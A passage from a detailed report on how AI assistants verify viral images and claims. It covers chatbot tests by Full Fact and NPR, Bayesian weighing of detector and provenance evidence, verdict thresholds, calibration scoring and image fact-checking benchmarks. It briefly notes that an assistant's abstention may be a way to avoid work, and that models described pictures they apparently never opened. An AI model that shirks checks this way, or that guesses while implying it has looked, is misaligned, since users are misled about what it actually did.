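At least 12 of the 27 would therefore have needed tracing to their source rather than an AI detector. The single false positive isn't reassuring, because Full Fact mostly checks things that turn out to be false, so the models had few chances to reject authentic pictures. Grok appears in 20 of the 27 entries, and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the newest Gemini model in the trial, appears in seven.

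OpenAI objected that Full Fact had used a developer interface instead of the ordinary ChatGPT app, and had sent links to social media posts rather than the files. The links matter because a model that can't open one may never see the picture. When asked about an AI-made image of a rally in Wigan, Gemini 3.1 Pro described the back of a bus and ChatGPT described a car boot sale, which suggests they may have been guessing. A model that hasn't seen a picture should tell the user so.

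Google objected that some of the Gemini models were out of date, and said its website "consistently debunked" the same claims when Google retested them. By then, Full Fact's articles were online. In Full Fact's second round of tests, several models switched to correct answers and cited those articles. Others remained wrong, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, which still labelled authentic footage of a 2020 market fire in the United Arab Emirates as AI-generated.

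### Why written claims are easier

Assistants do much better on some written claims. In mid-July 2026, NPR and NewsGuard put 30 questions about false stories from Russian, Chinese and Iranian propaganda to ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and Claude, all with web access. On average, the assistants debunked the story about three quarters of the time, according to NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*. False stories went unchallenged less often in the assistants' answers than on the first page of ordinary search results. NPR's standard was fairly strict, since an answer that affirmed the story and added a useful warning further down did not count as debunking it.

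NewsGuard's own audits fit this result. Its *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) found that in January 2026, 11 chatbots, including ChatGPT-5.2, repeated false claims in the news more than 28% of the time. Full Fact asked several chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* found that many answers were reliable, but some contained outdated facts or changed over time.

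An assistant can search for a written claim directly, but it has to describe a picture in words first, and the Tow Center's examples show how much information that can lose. The propaganda stories had also started spreading between December 2025 and July 2026, so fact-checkers had time to respond to many of them. Morgan Wack, who studied the verification requests on X described earlier, told NPR that AI tools make more errors when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce. This is usually the case in the first hours after a picture goes viral.

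Web search makes chatbots much more accurate about new events. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026), six chatbots tested in February 2026 answered 89–97% of questions about the day's news correctly with web search and 51–61% without it. These questions were about published news, so chatbots shouldn't be expected to reach 89–97% when verifying a suspicious photograph.

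Performance also depends on what a search returns. Stanford's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* describes how Matthew DeVerna and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google, Meta and DeepSeek. For each of more than 6,000 claims, the models had to predict which of six ratings PolitiFact had given it. The researchers scored them with macro F1, which combines how often a model is right when it assigns a rating with the share of that rating's claims it finds, then averages the results across the six ratings. A perfect score is 1.

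The models scored about 0.1 to 0.3 from memory alone. Reasoning added 0.06 on average. Web search helped OpenAI's models moderately, but Google's models rarely found useful sources. Supplying relevant summaries of PolitiFact's articles raised the best set-up's score from 0.27 to 0.90.

DeVerna and colleagues conclude that poor access to the right information limits these models more than weak reasoning does. The gain needs some discounting, because PolitiFact's own articles are the best possible source for predicting PolitiFact's ratings. The experiment shows that models can use a fact check when given one. It is much weaker evidence of how they would handle an image that nobody has checked yet, where the assistant must find and judge the evidence itself.

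### Newer models and better tools

Models from 2026 have closed some of the gaps. Claude Fable 5 caught all the AI-made portraits described earlier, but it also wrongly flagged many real ones. GPT-5.5 found most of its source videos by searching with words, so a description can work well when a strong model writes it. Watermark checks now cover more companies. *Google Launches New Website to Detect AI Fakes* (Novak, 2026) reports that Google's website SynthID.com, which opened on 7 October 2026, recognises images made with tools from Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and Kakao.

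Assistants still disagree about the same picture. In September 2026, an altered photograph from Donald Trump's White House dinner for Xi Jinping circulated. Grok repeatedly called it authentic, ChatGPT and Gemini rejected it, and Copilot said the evidence was insufficient (IBTimes UK, *Elon Musk's Grok Chatbot Defends a Fake State Dinner Photo as Real*, 2026). Copilot's answer was better than its "John Smith" report of the year before. But press photographers cover state dinners, so an assistant should look for their pictures before calling the evidence insufficient.

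In the Gaza case, GPT-5 treated an empty search as proof of fakery. A model with a proper image search can make the same mistake, because the mistake is in interpreting the result. *EviScene* (2026), an AI agent that can run reverse image searches, is instructed to treat an empty result as "an observation that the submitted query found no matching trace" and nothing stronger. It is also instructed to open a promising page or compare the pictures before relying on a match.

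Gemini made a related mistake in October, when Novak showed it a picture of Trump on a golf course with the Texas politician Ken Paxton and Grimace, a McDonald's mascot. Gemini answered that somebody had added Grimace to a real photograph of the two men, but Google's AI had made the whole picture, so no original photograph existed. Gemini would have needed to find an original to establish that the rest of the picture was a photograph, because no watermark check could have shown that.

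## Weighing the evidence to reach a verdict

An assistant has to decide how much weight to give a search that finds nothing, relative to a detector's flag or a matching skyline. Likelihood ratios put all of these on one scale, so the assistant can compare them even when they conflict.

### Bayes' rule with measured error rates

The odds formula used earlier for a single "AI" verdict is Bayes' rule, and it extends to several pieces of evidence:

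odds after the evidence = odds before × ratio 1 × ratio 2 × ratio 3 ...

Here each likelihood ratio compares a fake with an authentic item, so a ratio above 1 makes a fake more likely and a ratio below 1 makes it less likely. The probability is the odds divided by the odds plus one, so odds of 3 to 1 become 3/4, or 75%.

In the audit by Blachez and colleagues, ZeroGPT flagged 14 of 15 heavily altered images (93.3%) and 3 of 15 authentic ones (20%), so a flag was about 4.7 times as likely for an altered image as for an authentic one (93.3 / 20). It passed one altered image and 12 authentic ones, so a pass was 1/12 as likely for an altered image as for an authentic one.

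| Probability of a fake before the check | Odds before | Odds after a flag | Probability after a flag | Probability after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 to 9 | 4.7 to 9 | 34% | 1% |
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 4.7 to 1 | 82% | 8% |

How often a much better detector's flags are correct also depends on the prior. Jia and colleagues give an example of a detector that catches 90% of synthetic items and wrongly flags only 1% of the others, a likelihood ratio of 90. If 1% of the items are synthetic, only about 48% of its flags are correct.

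Fifteen images per group are too few to estimate a ratio precisely. A standard 95% interval for ZeroGPT's ratio runs from about 1.7 to 13, so the 34% in the table could be anywhere from 16% to 59%. Hive and Sightengine flagged no authentic images, so simple division makes their ratios infinite. A common correction is to add 0.5 to every count, which gives a ratio of about 11 for Sightengine and 19 or 23 for Hive, depending on which of Hive's two published detection figures is right.

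The calculation so far leaves out the audit's third category, lightly edited images in which only the lighting and background had changed. ZeroGPT flagged 80% of these too. Suppose, for illustration, that 70% of the pictures people check are untouched, 20% have a cosmetic AI edit and 10% have an edit that changes their meaning. Among the pictures ZeroGPT flags, those shares become 36%, 41% and 24%. The most likely explanation for a flag is then a cosmetic AI edit to a picture of a real scene.

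Larger samples of viral images give much weaker ratios. *The Synthetic Media Shift* (Chrysidis, Papadopoulos and Papadopoulos, 2026) uses posts from X's Community Notes, where users write corrections that other users rate. It tests three detectors and three general AI models on 10,866 AI-made images from 2023 to 2025 and an equal number of authentic images with false captions.

| System | AI images flagged | Authentic images flagged | Ratio of a flag | A 10% prior becomes |
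|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPAI (detector) | 41.5% | 24.7% | 1.7 | 16% |
| RINE (detector) | 52.8% | 30.5% | 1.7 | 16% |
| B-Free (detector) | 52.7% | 27.8% | 1.9 | 17% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 70.2% | 31.0% | 2.3 | 20% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 52.3% | 21.2% | 2.5 | 22% |
| GPT-5-mini | 55.0% | 15.1% | 3.7 | 29% |

In WildAIGC-Bench, where the authentic photographs came largely from news sites, B-Free wrongly flagged 3.1% of authentic images and had a ratio of 11.6. On pictures from X, it wrongly flagged 27.8% of authentic images, and the ratio fell to 1.9. Keyword matching and an AI model assigned the labels in the X collection, so some are wrong, but a manual check confirmed more than 90% of the image labels. Allowing for that many errors raises B-Free's ratio only to about 2.2.

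Ratios also go out of date. B-Free detected 71% of the AI images from early 2023 but only 42% of those from late 2025, while false positives stayed roughly level. Its ratio for the newest images was therefore about 1.5, which means a positive result was almost no evidence that an image was AI-generated.

### What share of viral media is AI-made

The prior should come from the kind of item in question, and the best recent counts disagree because they count different things.

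Chrysidis and colleagues have the largest collection, about 152,000 posts that Community Notes contributors considered misleading between January 2021 and January 2026:

| | Authentic, with a false caption | Edited | AI-made |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images (66,135) | 60.2% | 23.3% | 16.3% |
| Videos (86,131) | 75.6% | 9.3% | 12.8% |

False captions were nearly four times as common as AI generation among the images and six times as common among the videos. *Chatbot Engagement Does Not Always Beget Metalearning* (September 2026) likewise describes authentic images in a false context as the largest category of visual misinformation that professional fact-checkers handle.

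The AI share is higher for an item that people ask about today, for two reasons. The number of notes on AI-made media has risen steadily, and fastest for video. AI-made images were also 1.56 times as common among the top 1% of posts by engagement as in the collection overall. Multiplying the 16.3% by 1.56 gives an AI share of about 25% for misleading images that go viral.

Fact-checkers' own figures are in a similar range but vary from month to month. EDMO's *After Ceuta, Disinformation Fuels Racism and Religious Intolerance* (2026) reports that 15% of the 1,525 fact checks its European network published in September involved AI. Jornal Económico's *Desinformação criada com recurso à IA volta a aumentar* (2026) gives the July figure as 18%. Both figures include claims with no picture, so the AI share among pictures is probably higher. ImageWhisperer's *Monthly Fact Check Intelligence Report*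 (2026) found AI in 33% of 943 claims worldwide in March, when the Iran war dominated. In May, ImageWhisperer found it in 25% of 379 claims.

All of these samples consist almost entirely of content that turned out to be misleading, but someone who asks "is this real?" may well be looking at an honest post. Grok rated about half of the doubted posts in Wack and Warren's sample as true. If half of the viral images people ask about are misleading and a quarter of those are AI-made, the prior probability that an image is AI-made is about 12%. In a month like March 2026, it might be 17%. The same reasoning gives about 30% for a false caption on an image and 38% for one on a video. These estimates are rough because Grok's ratings are weak evidence, but they are a better starting point than 50%.

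Items that already look suspicious to specialists need a different prior. WITNESS's *Public Comment on the Role of Generative AI in Elections* (2026) reports that about a third of the cases sent to its Deepfake Rapid Response Force were authentic media that someone had falsely called AI. Even in that selected group, the prior that an item is AI-generated can't be much above two thirds.

The assistant should then adjust the prior for the details of the case. Tal Hagin's stricter standard of proof for government accounts amounts to giving their posts a lower prior probability of being fake. That is reasonable for wholly AI-made footage, but a government's record of posting altered media, as with Netanyahu's Farsi video, should raise the probability again.

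### Provenance on the same scale

Nobody has measured likelihood ratios for most provenance evidence, so the numbers in this table are invented to illustrate the method. A ratio above 1 counts against the post.

| Evidence | Probability if the post is false | Probability if it is true | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Archived exact copy from before the claimed event | 40% | 0.1% | 400 |
| Search result with an earlier date but no archived copy | 40% | 5% | 8 |
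| Independent footage of the same scene | 0.3% | 30% | 1/100 |
| Credit from an established photo agency | 2% | 20% | 1/10 |
| No match in the archive of the agency named in the post | 100% | 5% | 20 |
| No match for an hour-old phone video, newly faked or real | 99% | 99% | 1 |

The archived copy is such strong evidence because it would be very unlikely to exist if the caption were true. If a picture shows an event on 1 March, an exact copy from February can exist only if somebody got a date wrong. A likelihood ratio of 400 raises the probability that the caption is false from 30% to 99.4%. An undated page with an early date beside it in the search results raises it only to 77%, because such dates are often wrong.

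However, an old copy may be useless for the origin question. The supposed picture of the Unite the Kingdom march had an older copy, but Google's AI had still made or edited it. The ratio depends on the claim as well as the evidence, so an assistant needs to calculate it separately for each claim.

The last two rows show that the weight of a failed search depends on how likely the search was to find a real image. An agency keeps its own pictures, so its archive should contain any photograph that carries its name. If the photograph is missing, a 10% prior that the post is false rises to 69%. A general reverse image search is a weaker test. At the 70% success rate used earlier for published news photographs, an empty result has a ratio of 3.3 and raises the same prior to 27%. For a phone video uploaded an hour ago, a search would find nothing whether the video was real or newly generated, so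 the prior stays at 10%.

An empty search can count slightly in a video's favour when the concern is recycled footage. In the test of manipulated videos described earlier, Google Lens missed the source 74% of the time. If that miss rate applies, an empty Lens search lowers a 38% prior for recycled footage only to about 31%.

### When five sources count as one

Multiplying the ratios is valid only if each one accounts for the evidence already counted. The second ratio must be how many times more probable the second result is under one hypothesis than the other, given the first result. If the first result makes the second almost certain under both hypotheses, the second ratio is close to 1.

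If five detectors each have ZeroGPT's error rates and all five flag a picture, multiplying their likelihood ratios of 4.7 gives a combined ratio of roughly 2,200, which would raise a 10% prior to 99.6%. But if all five wrongly flag the same authentic photographs, for instance the 20% that are blurred, and catch the same fakes, the combined ratio is still 4.7 and the probability is 34%.

Partial overlap in the detectors' errors weakens the combined evidence nearly as much. If half of each detector's false positives come from blurred photographs that fool all five, and every other result is independent, authentic pictures get five flags about 10% of the time and fakes about 71% of the time, for a ratio of 7. In general, if some share of authentic pictures fools every detector, the combined ratio can't exceed 1 divided by that share. If that share is 5%, the ratio can't exceed 20, even with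 fifty detectors.

Unanimous flags are also rare. In the audit by Blachez and colleagues, Sightengine caught at most five of the 15 heavy edits, so the five tools can't have unanimously flagged more than five.

Jia and colleagues recommend grouping signals that share training data, an issuer or a vulnerability, and counting each group as one piece of evidence. Two checks of different kinds are stronger evidence than two of the same kind. Chrysidis and colleagues show an AI-generated picture of the pope with a rainbow flag that all three detectors missed and all three general models caught, probably because the scene was implausible. The pattern was reversed for a picture of Joe Biden. These are only two examples, but they fit the idea that detectors rely on fine texture while general models rely on what the picture depicts.

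The same applies to agency credits. If one credit has a ratio of 1/10, five independent credits would have a combined ratio of 1/100,000. But five agencies that received the picture from SalamPix count as one credit, plus whatever checking each agency did itself.

AI assistants have created a newer form of this dependence. Chrysidis and colleagues found that Community Notes often link to Grok's replies, or to shared conversations with Grok or ChatGPT, as evidence that an image is AI-made. An assistant that counts such a note as confirmation may be treating its own earlier answer as independent evidence. It should follow the link to check what evidence the note relies on.

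### Should provenance always outrank a detector?

A simple policy would be to rank provenance evidence above a detector score whenever the two conflict. The Netanyahu café video supports this policy. With a 10% prior that his office had faked the video, Hive's flag raises the probability of a fake to 68%. This uses the likelihood ratio of 19 from Hive's results on still images, which is generous for a video. The café's own photographs, at the illustrative ratio of 1/100 for independent footage, lower the probability to 2%. The fixed ranking would have led to the same verdict without any arithmetic.

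SalamPix is a counterexample to strictly ranking provenance evidence above forensic findings. Under that ranking, the agency credit would have outranked any forensic finding, and the pictures would have stayed online. A camera date in Exif data would also outrank a detector. Yet on images like those from the Canadian election, a flag from the detector that Livernoche and colleagues trained, which has a ratio of about 36, should count for more than a date anyone could have typed.

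Amending the ranking so that only strong provenance takes precedence is sensible, but deciding which provenance is strong already requires some weighing.

The better defence of a fixed order is practical. Readers can follow it, and an editor can see which step decided the verdict and check it. It is also harder to game, since faking an old copy takes far more effort than getting a fake past a public detector. Above all, a fixed order doesn't depend on invented numbers. An assistant that can choose between 10 and 100 for the café's photographs can reach almost any verdict and present the result as mathematics. A firm rule might also have kept the journalists in the Mississippi experiment from doubting checks they had already completed.

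Weighing works better when the strength of evidence varies more within categories than between them. In the illustrative table, the provenance ratio for an older copy alone ranges from 8 to 400, depending on how well its date was recorded. Weighing can also combine several modest clues that would not decide the case individually, and it shows how much doubt remains. The order of the checks does not affect the result because the ratios are multiplied.

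Jia and colleagues object to a cruder method, which averages a detector score, a watermark and a signed record into one trust score. The three often concern different claims, so their average has no clear meaning. They would also keep an unresolved conflict visible in the record instead of resolving it in favor of the larger score. Both points are compatible with likelihood ratios, provided the assistant calculates a separate ratio for each claim and reports any strong evidence against its verdict.

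The most defensible policy is probably for an assistant to look for provenance first, because provenance evidence can have very large likelihood ratios. It would then treat all its detectors as one group and cap the group's likelihood ratio at a value such as 10, unless someone had measured a higher one on similar material. With a cap of 10, detectors can raise a 10% prior to at most 53%, which justifies more checking but not an accusation.

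Young and colleagues give detectors a similar role, calling them a last resort for media without a signature, watermark or fingerprint, and the main defence against fakes from open-source or custom-built models. They speculate that proprietary detectors could be about 95% accurate on known generators when nobody is trying to fool them, but less accurate when AI has changed or extended only part of a picture. If the 95% applied equally to real and fake items, a detector would be 19 times as likely to flag a fake item as a real one.

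A detector's result should therefore move the verdict under these conditions:

- The question is whether AI made or altered the file. For a false caption, the ratio is about 1.
- Someone has recently measured the detector's error rates on comparable files, including compressed ones if the file is compressed.
- The detector received the best available copy, without the frame of a screenshot.
- Nobody is likely to have tested the file against this detector before posting it.
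- The result separates a changed scene from a cosmetic edit, or another check does.
- No dated older copy or independent footage has already settled the origin.

A flag can meet these conditions more easily than a pass can. On the images from X, a pass from B-Free had a likelihood ratio of about 0.65, which lowers a 10% prior only to 7%.

### From a probability to a verdict

A probability of 82% doesn't determine what an assistant should tell the user. That also depends on the cost of being wrong. Let p be the probability that an item is fake, C_FP the cost of falsely accusing an authentic item, and C_FN the cost of missing a fake. Calling the item fake has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_FP, and declining to do so has an expected cost of p × C_FN. The accusation is the cheaper choice when:

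p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

If a false accusation is nine times as bad as a missed fake, the threshold is 9 / (9 + 1), or 90%. A ZeroGPT flag doesn't raise the probability that far from either prior in the first table. In odds, the threshold is 9 to 1, so an item with a 10% prior needs a combined ratio of at least 81. Even GPT-5.6 Sol's ratio of about 57 on portraits would be too low.

The nine-to-one ratio is a choice that should change with the situation. When a newsroom is deciding which clips to examine first, a false alarm wastes only a few minutes, and treating a false alarm and a missed fake as equally bad would put the threshold at 50%. For a public claim that a named photographer fabricated a picture, a ratio of 99 to 1 and a threshold of 99% seem more appropriate. Jia and colleagues make the same argument without the formula. They say that a sensitive signal may justify an internal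 review, but that restricting a post's reach requires more evidence and public attribution requires the strongest corroboration.

Sometimes missing a fake is the worse mistake. If a user gets a voice message in which a relative begs for money, believing a fake might be nine times as bad as doubting a real message, so the assistant should urge caution once the probability of a fake passes 10%. It should then advise the user to call the relative back on a known number. It shouldn't say that the recording is fake, because that claim has a higher threshold.

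An item that falls short of the threshold for "fake" may still be fake, so calling it authentic requires a separate threshold. That threshold depends on how the harm of endorsing a fake compares with the harm of leaving a real item unconfirmed. If the ratio is again 9 to 1, the assistant should call an item authentic only when the probability that it is fake is below 10%. Between 10% and 90%, it should abstain.

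Under this rule, an assistant could call every picture in a feed authentic without examining any of them, and if only 5% were fake, it would usually be right. So a verdict of "authentic" should also require at least one strong piece of evidence about the item itself, such as a second photographer's picture of the same scene or the original file from a known source, and a failure to find signs of AI shouldn't count.

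Assistants will often have to abstain from a verdict. According to WITNESS's *New Global Benchmark Sets Standard for Truly Effective AI Detection*, 36% of the cases its specialists analysed gave no reliable result, for reasons including poor media quality and detectors' unrepresentative training data. An assistant that always gave a verdict on such material would be claiming to know more than the specialists did.

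Abstaining can also be a way to avoid work, as Copilot's answer about the White House dinner photograph may have been. Before abstaining, an assistant should run the checks that could change the odds most, usually by looking for an older copy and for images of the same event from a second camera. It should then explain which way the evidence leans and what would settle the matter.

The wording of a verdict should match the probability that the item is AI-made. Above 90%, an assistant can say "very probably AI-made", and below 10% it can say "very probably authentic" if it has evidence about the item itself. In between, a verdict such as "not verified, but more likely real" is more useful than refusing to judge. The assistant should say "this is fake" or "this is real" only in the rare cases where the evidence is as strong as the BBC's dated upload, and only about the claim that the evidence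 settles.

### A verdict in three parts

Take an invented case. A user uploads a picture posted an hour ago, supposedly of a fire that morning at a fuel depot. ZeroGPT flags it, which raises a 10% prior for AI to 34%. A crane and two silos in the picture match satellite images of the depot. Somebody could have started from a real photograph of the place and added flames, so the match deserves only a modest ratio, say 1/3. The probability of a fake falls to about 15%, which is inside the range for abstaining. A good reply would be:

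> The fire service confirmed a fire at the depot at 7:40 this morning. The picture probably shows the right place, because the crane and silos match satellite images, but its date is unconfirmed, so it could show an earlier fire there. The picture is more likely real than made or altered by AI, but that is also unconfirmed. One detector flagged it, but that detector wrongly flagged 3 of 15 authentic news photographs in a test. A search found no earlier copy, which is normal for a picture this new. The original file, or another person's picture of the same fire, could settle both the date and whether AI was used. I last checked at 8:50.

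The reply should include the time because better evidence may appear within hours, as the café's photographs did. It should omit the detector's raw score, which the user would probably read as a probability.

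## Measuring whether verdicts are accurate, calibrated and supported

If an assistant says "very probably AI-made" only when it puts the probability above 90%, more than nine in ten of the pictures it describes that way should be AI-made. To check this, testers need pictures whose true status they know. They also need several measures of performance, because an assistant can do well on one and badly on another.

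### Four scores

Plain accuracy, the share of verdicts that are right, misleads when one answer is much more common than the other. If 75% of the test pictures are fake, an assistant that calls everything fake scores 75%. Balanced accuracy corrects for this:

balanced accuracy = (share of fakes called fake + share of authentic items called authentic) / 2

The same assistant now scores (100% + 0%) / 2 = 50%, no better than tossing a coin.

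The Brier score measures how close an assistant's stated probabilities are to the outcomes. It is the average of (p − y)² over all items, where p is the probability the assistant gave to "fake" and y is 1 for a fake and 0 for an authentic item. Lower is better. An assistant that is always certain and right scores 0, one that always says 50% scores 0.25, and one that is always certain and wrong scores 1.

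An assistant gets its best expected Brier score by stating the probability it really believes. Suppose an item is fake with probability q and the assistant states p. The expected score is:

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The assistant's answer does not affect the term q(1 − q). The term (p − q)² is zero only when p equals q, so overstating or understating its confidence makes the assistant's expected score worse. Statisticians call a score with this property "proper". Many scores that seem reasonable are not proper. If testers used the plain distance between p and the outcome instead of its square, the expected score would be q + p(1 − 2q), which falls as p rises whenever q is above 50%. An assistant that believed 60% would then get its best expected score by claiming 100%.

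Calibration error measures how far stated confidence is from actual accuracy. Testers group the verdicts by stated confidence, find the gap in each group between the average confidence and the share correct, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together* (2026), a study of deepfake videos, uses this measure under its usual name, expected calibration error.

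The last tool is a curve that plots the error rate against the share of questions answered. Testers first count only the assistant's most confident verdicts as answers, then lower the confidence threshold step by step until every verdict counts. If the assistant is less confident on hard cases, the error rate stays low until those cases are included.

### Scoring two assistants by hand

Two hypothetical assistants each judge ten pictures, five fake and five authentic. Each misses one fake and wrongly flags one authentic picture. The bold assistant is 95% confident in every verdict. The careful one is 95% confident about six pictures, all of which it gets right, and 60% confident about the other four, of which it gets two right.

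A verdict with confidence c adds (1 − c)² to the Brier total if it is right and c² if it is wrong. The two scores are therefore:

bold: (8 × 0.05² + 2 × 0.95²) / 10 = 0.18

careful: (6 × 0.05² + 2 × 0.4² + 2 × 0.6²) / 10 = 0.11

| | Bold | Careful |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Brier score | 0.18 | 0.11 |
| Calibration error | 15 points | 7 points |
| Errors if it answers only when 95% confident | 2 of 10 | 0 of 6 |

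They have the same balanced accuracy, but a user would much rather have the careful one, because it expresses doubt about the pictures it gets wrong. Calibration error isn't enough by itself either. An assistant that said "50% likely to be fake" about all ten pictures would be useless, but its calibration error would be zero because half of them are fake. The problem would show up in its Brier score, which would be 0.25.

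### Right answers with bad reasons

None of the four scores measures whether the evidence supports the verdict. *RW-Post* (Xu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) describes a photograph said to show 26 corrupt politicians in China shortly before their execution. The paper's system correctly judged the claim false, but it cited a page of Getty Images search results titled "3,619 Death Row Inmate Stock Photos" and a general article about China's anti-corruption campaign, neither of which mentions the photograph. A human fact-checker had found the original caption, which identifies the scene as a 2004 sentencing rally for convicted criminals in Wenzhou. Both verdicts count as correct, but only the caption would convince someone who doubted them.

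*EviScene*, from October 2026, introduces EviLens, a benchmark that scores reasons as well as verdicts. It has 10,174 images, including 1,527 in the test set. A system receives an image with no caption and decides whether evidence supports or refutes the situation it depicts. An AI-generated picture of a real event counts as supported, so the benchmark tests whether the depicted situation is real rather than how the image was made. The team generated about four fifths of the images, many of them with a deliberate error such as a wrong number on a scoreboard or a meeting that never took place, and collected the rest from the web.

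Its measure of evidence sufficiency is the share of all test images for which the verdict is correct and the stated reasons would establish the decisive fact. The reasons can differ from the reference answer as long as they prove the same verdict. Five models took the test twice, once from the image alone and once as agents that could take up to 24 actions, such as searching, opening pages and comparing pictures.

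| Model | Balanced accuracy, image alone | Balanced accuracy, investigating | Correct and supported, image alone | Correct and supported, investigating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 75.9% | 78.1% | 3.7% | 50.5% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 75.6% | 81.6% | 9.1% | 42.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.6% | 62.4% | 5.6% | 32.7% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 68.7% | 71.7% | 6.7% | 43.3% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 65.7% | 72.3% | 1.7% | 42.9% |

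Investigation barely changed how often GPT-5.5 was right, but it made the correct verdicts much better supported. When the model saw only the image, about 5% of its correct verdicts had enough support to give a sceptical reader good reason to believe them. After investigation, about 67% did, and the remaining third still lacked that support.

Some of the rise from 3.7% to 50.5% probably comes from the format. The prompt for judging from the image alone asked for a verdict and a short reason, while the agents wrote a report with citations. Gemini 3.7 Flash also graded all the answers, including its own, although it rated GPT-5.5's investigations as better supported than its own. Neither problem seems big enough to explain so large a rise.

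Gemini 3.1 Pro's results show why balanced accuracy matters. Given only the image, the model correctly refuted 97% of the refuted images but accepted only 29% of the supported ones. Its plain accuracy still works out to about 80%, compared with 74% for GPT-5.5, because three quarters of the test images are refuted and Gemini refuted nearly everything.

### What each search tool adds

The team also trained the small Qwen model for this task, which raised its balanced accuracy to 79.1% and its share of correct and supported verdicts to 52.3%. They then removed one group of tools at a time.

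| Tools available | Balanced accuracy | Correct and supported |
|---|---|---|
| All | 79.1% | 52.3% |
| No web search by text | 74.4% | 35.9% |
| No image retrieval (reverse image search, or finding pictures by text) | 74.5% | 40.0% |
| No inspection (opening pages, comparing pictures) | 76.6% | 46.0% |

Each removal lowered balanced accuracy by at most 5 points but lowered the share of supported verdicts by 6 to 16 points. Search provides most of the value for a user who wants to check the answer, but a tester who looked only at accuracy would conclude that it helps only a little.

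The ranking of the tools shouldn't be applied to viral pictures. Most of the EviLens images are new, so reverse image search can't find earlier copies of them. They also have no captions, so the most common problem in practice, an old picture with a new description, hardly arises unless the false description is visible in the picture itself. For material like the Tianjin clip, losing image retrieval would probably hurt more than losing text search.

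EviLens also doesn't measure calibration. Systems must answer "real" or "fake" without giving a probability, and a system that keeps declining to answer is marked wrong on that item. The abstentions recommended in the previous section would therefore lower an assistant's score.

### How other benchmarks compare

*WorldFact-Bench* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) pairs 1,274 real pictures with copies that each change one checkable fact. For example, the copy of a film poster might credit an actor who wasn't in the film. A system sees one picture at a time and gets a pair right only if it accepts the original and rejects the copy. Tossing a coin for each picture would get 25% of pairs right on average. The specialised image detectors got between 2% and 14%, mostly because they called both pictures real. One system called every picture real and another called every picture fake, so both scored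 zero.

RW-Post uses social media posts that the fact-checking site Snopes has examined, and systems must judge whether each claim is true, false or unproven. *The Automatic Verification of Image-Text Claims (AVerImaTeC) Shared Task* (Cao, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition using AVerImaTeC, a dataset that also pairs claims with images. A correct verdict earns credit only if the system's evidence covers enough of what human annotators found. *VeriTaS* (Rothermel, Kornmann and colleagues, 2026) presents a much larger dataset of the same name, which has 25,000 claims in 54 languages and includes video. Systems rate each claim from −1 (certainly false or misleading) to +1 (certainly sound), and the main score is the average squared error.

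| Benchmark | Task | Evidence allowed | Best result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EviLens | Judge the situation in an image without a caption | Web and image search, with fact-checking sites blocked | 81.6% balanced accuracy; 52.3% correct and supported | *EviScene* |
| WorldFact-Bench | Accept an original and reject its altered copy | None, or web retrieval | 32.2% of pairs, by Gemini 3.5 Flash without retrieval | Chen and colleagues |
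| RW-Post | Rate a post as true, false or unproven | None, supplied evidence, or filtered web search | 57.8% accuracy with search; 84.5% with supplied evidence | Xu and colleagues |
| AVerImaTeC | Give one of four verdicts on a claim with images | A supplied collection or web search, limited to pages older than the claim | 54.6% correct with adequate evidence | Cao and colleagues |
| VeriTaS | Rate a claim, often with images or video, from −1 to +1 | Memory alone, or web search limited to before the claim | Squared error of 0.183, by Claude Opus 4.6 with search | Rothermel and colleagues |

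The numbers aren't comparable across rows, and some of the models are old, such as GPT-4o-mini, which produced both RW-Post results. But they indicate that finding the right evidence is a large part of the difficulty. On RW-Post, GPT-4o-mini was right 31% of the time from a post's text alone and 84.5% of the time with the evidence from Snopes's article. On WorldFact-Bench, one agent got 18% of pairs right without the reference evidence, 50% with it, and 75% when also told which object and detail to check. DeVerna's experiment with PolitiFact's articles had a similar result. In all three cases, someone who already knew the answer had selected the evidence, so the scores with that evidence are upper bounds rather than forecasts.

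More evidence can also make a verdict worse. *Is a Picture Worth a Thousand Words?* (2026) tested four models on a set of claims, first with the correct written evidence and then with an image retrieved by search added to it. Adding the image lowered accuracy for all four. GPT-4o fell from 64% to 63%, and Llama 3.2 Vision had the largest drop, from 50% to 41%. A benchmark that rewards systems for collecting as much evidence as possible could therefore encourage them to gather material that makes their verdicts less accurate.

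Evidence is hard to score reliably. When people compared the AVerImaTeC entries with the reference evidence, their ratings correlated with one another at about 0.5 to 0.6 (1 would be perfect agreement), but the automatic scores correlated with theirs at only 0.31 to 0.36. For the winning team, the correlation on coverage was practically zero. EviLens uses a different automatic scorer and different criteria, so its figures may be more reliable. Still, anyone who relies on an automatic score for evidence should have people check a sample.

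### When the answer leaks into the test

Most of these benchmarks draw on published fact-checks. If a fact-check was in a model's training data, or the model's search finds it during the test, the score reflects the fact-checker's work.

Rothermel and colleagues tested whether models do better on claims from before their training data ended. Without search, the models' average squared error was roughly 0.6 on those claims and above 0.8 on later ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro's error rose from about 0.3 to more than 0.7. Rating every claim 0, for "not enough information", gives an error of about 1, so much of the models' apparent skill came from memory. The team adds new claims every quarter so that the test keeps including some that are more recent than the models' training data. In the AVerImaTeC competition, most teams did better on newer claims, but only 22 of the 352 test claims were recent enough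 for this comparison.

Leakage through search is easier to prevent. RW-Post and EviLens block fact-checking sites, and several benchmarks allow only pages older than the claim or the fact-check. These rules suit tests of how an assistant judges a picture in its first hours, but they are too strict for a picture that has circulated for a week, when an assistant does best to find the article that has already debunked it. Full Fact measures both abilities by asking the same question before and after a fact-check is published.

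### When the share of fakes changes

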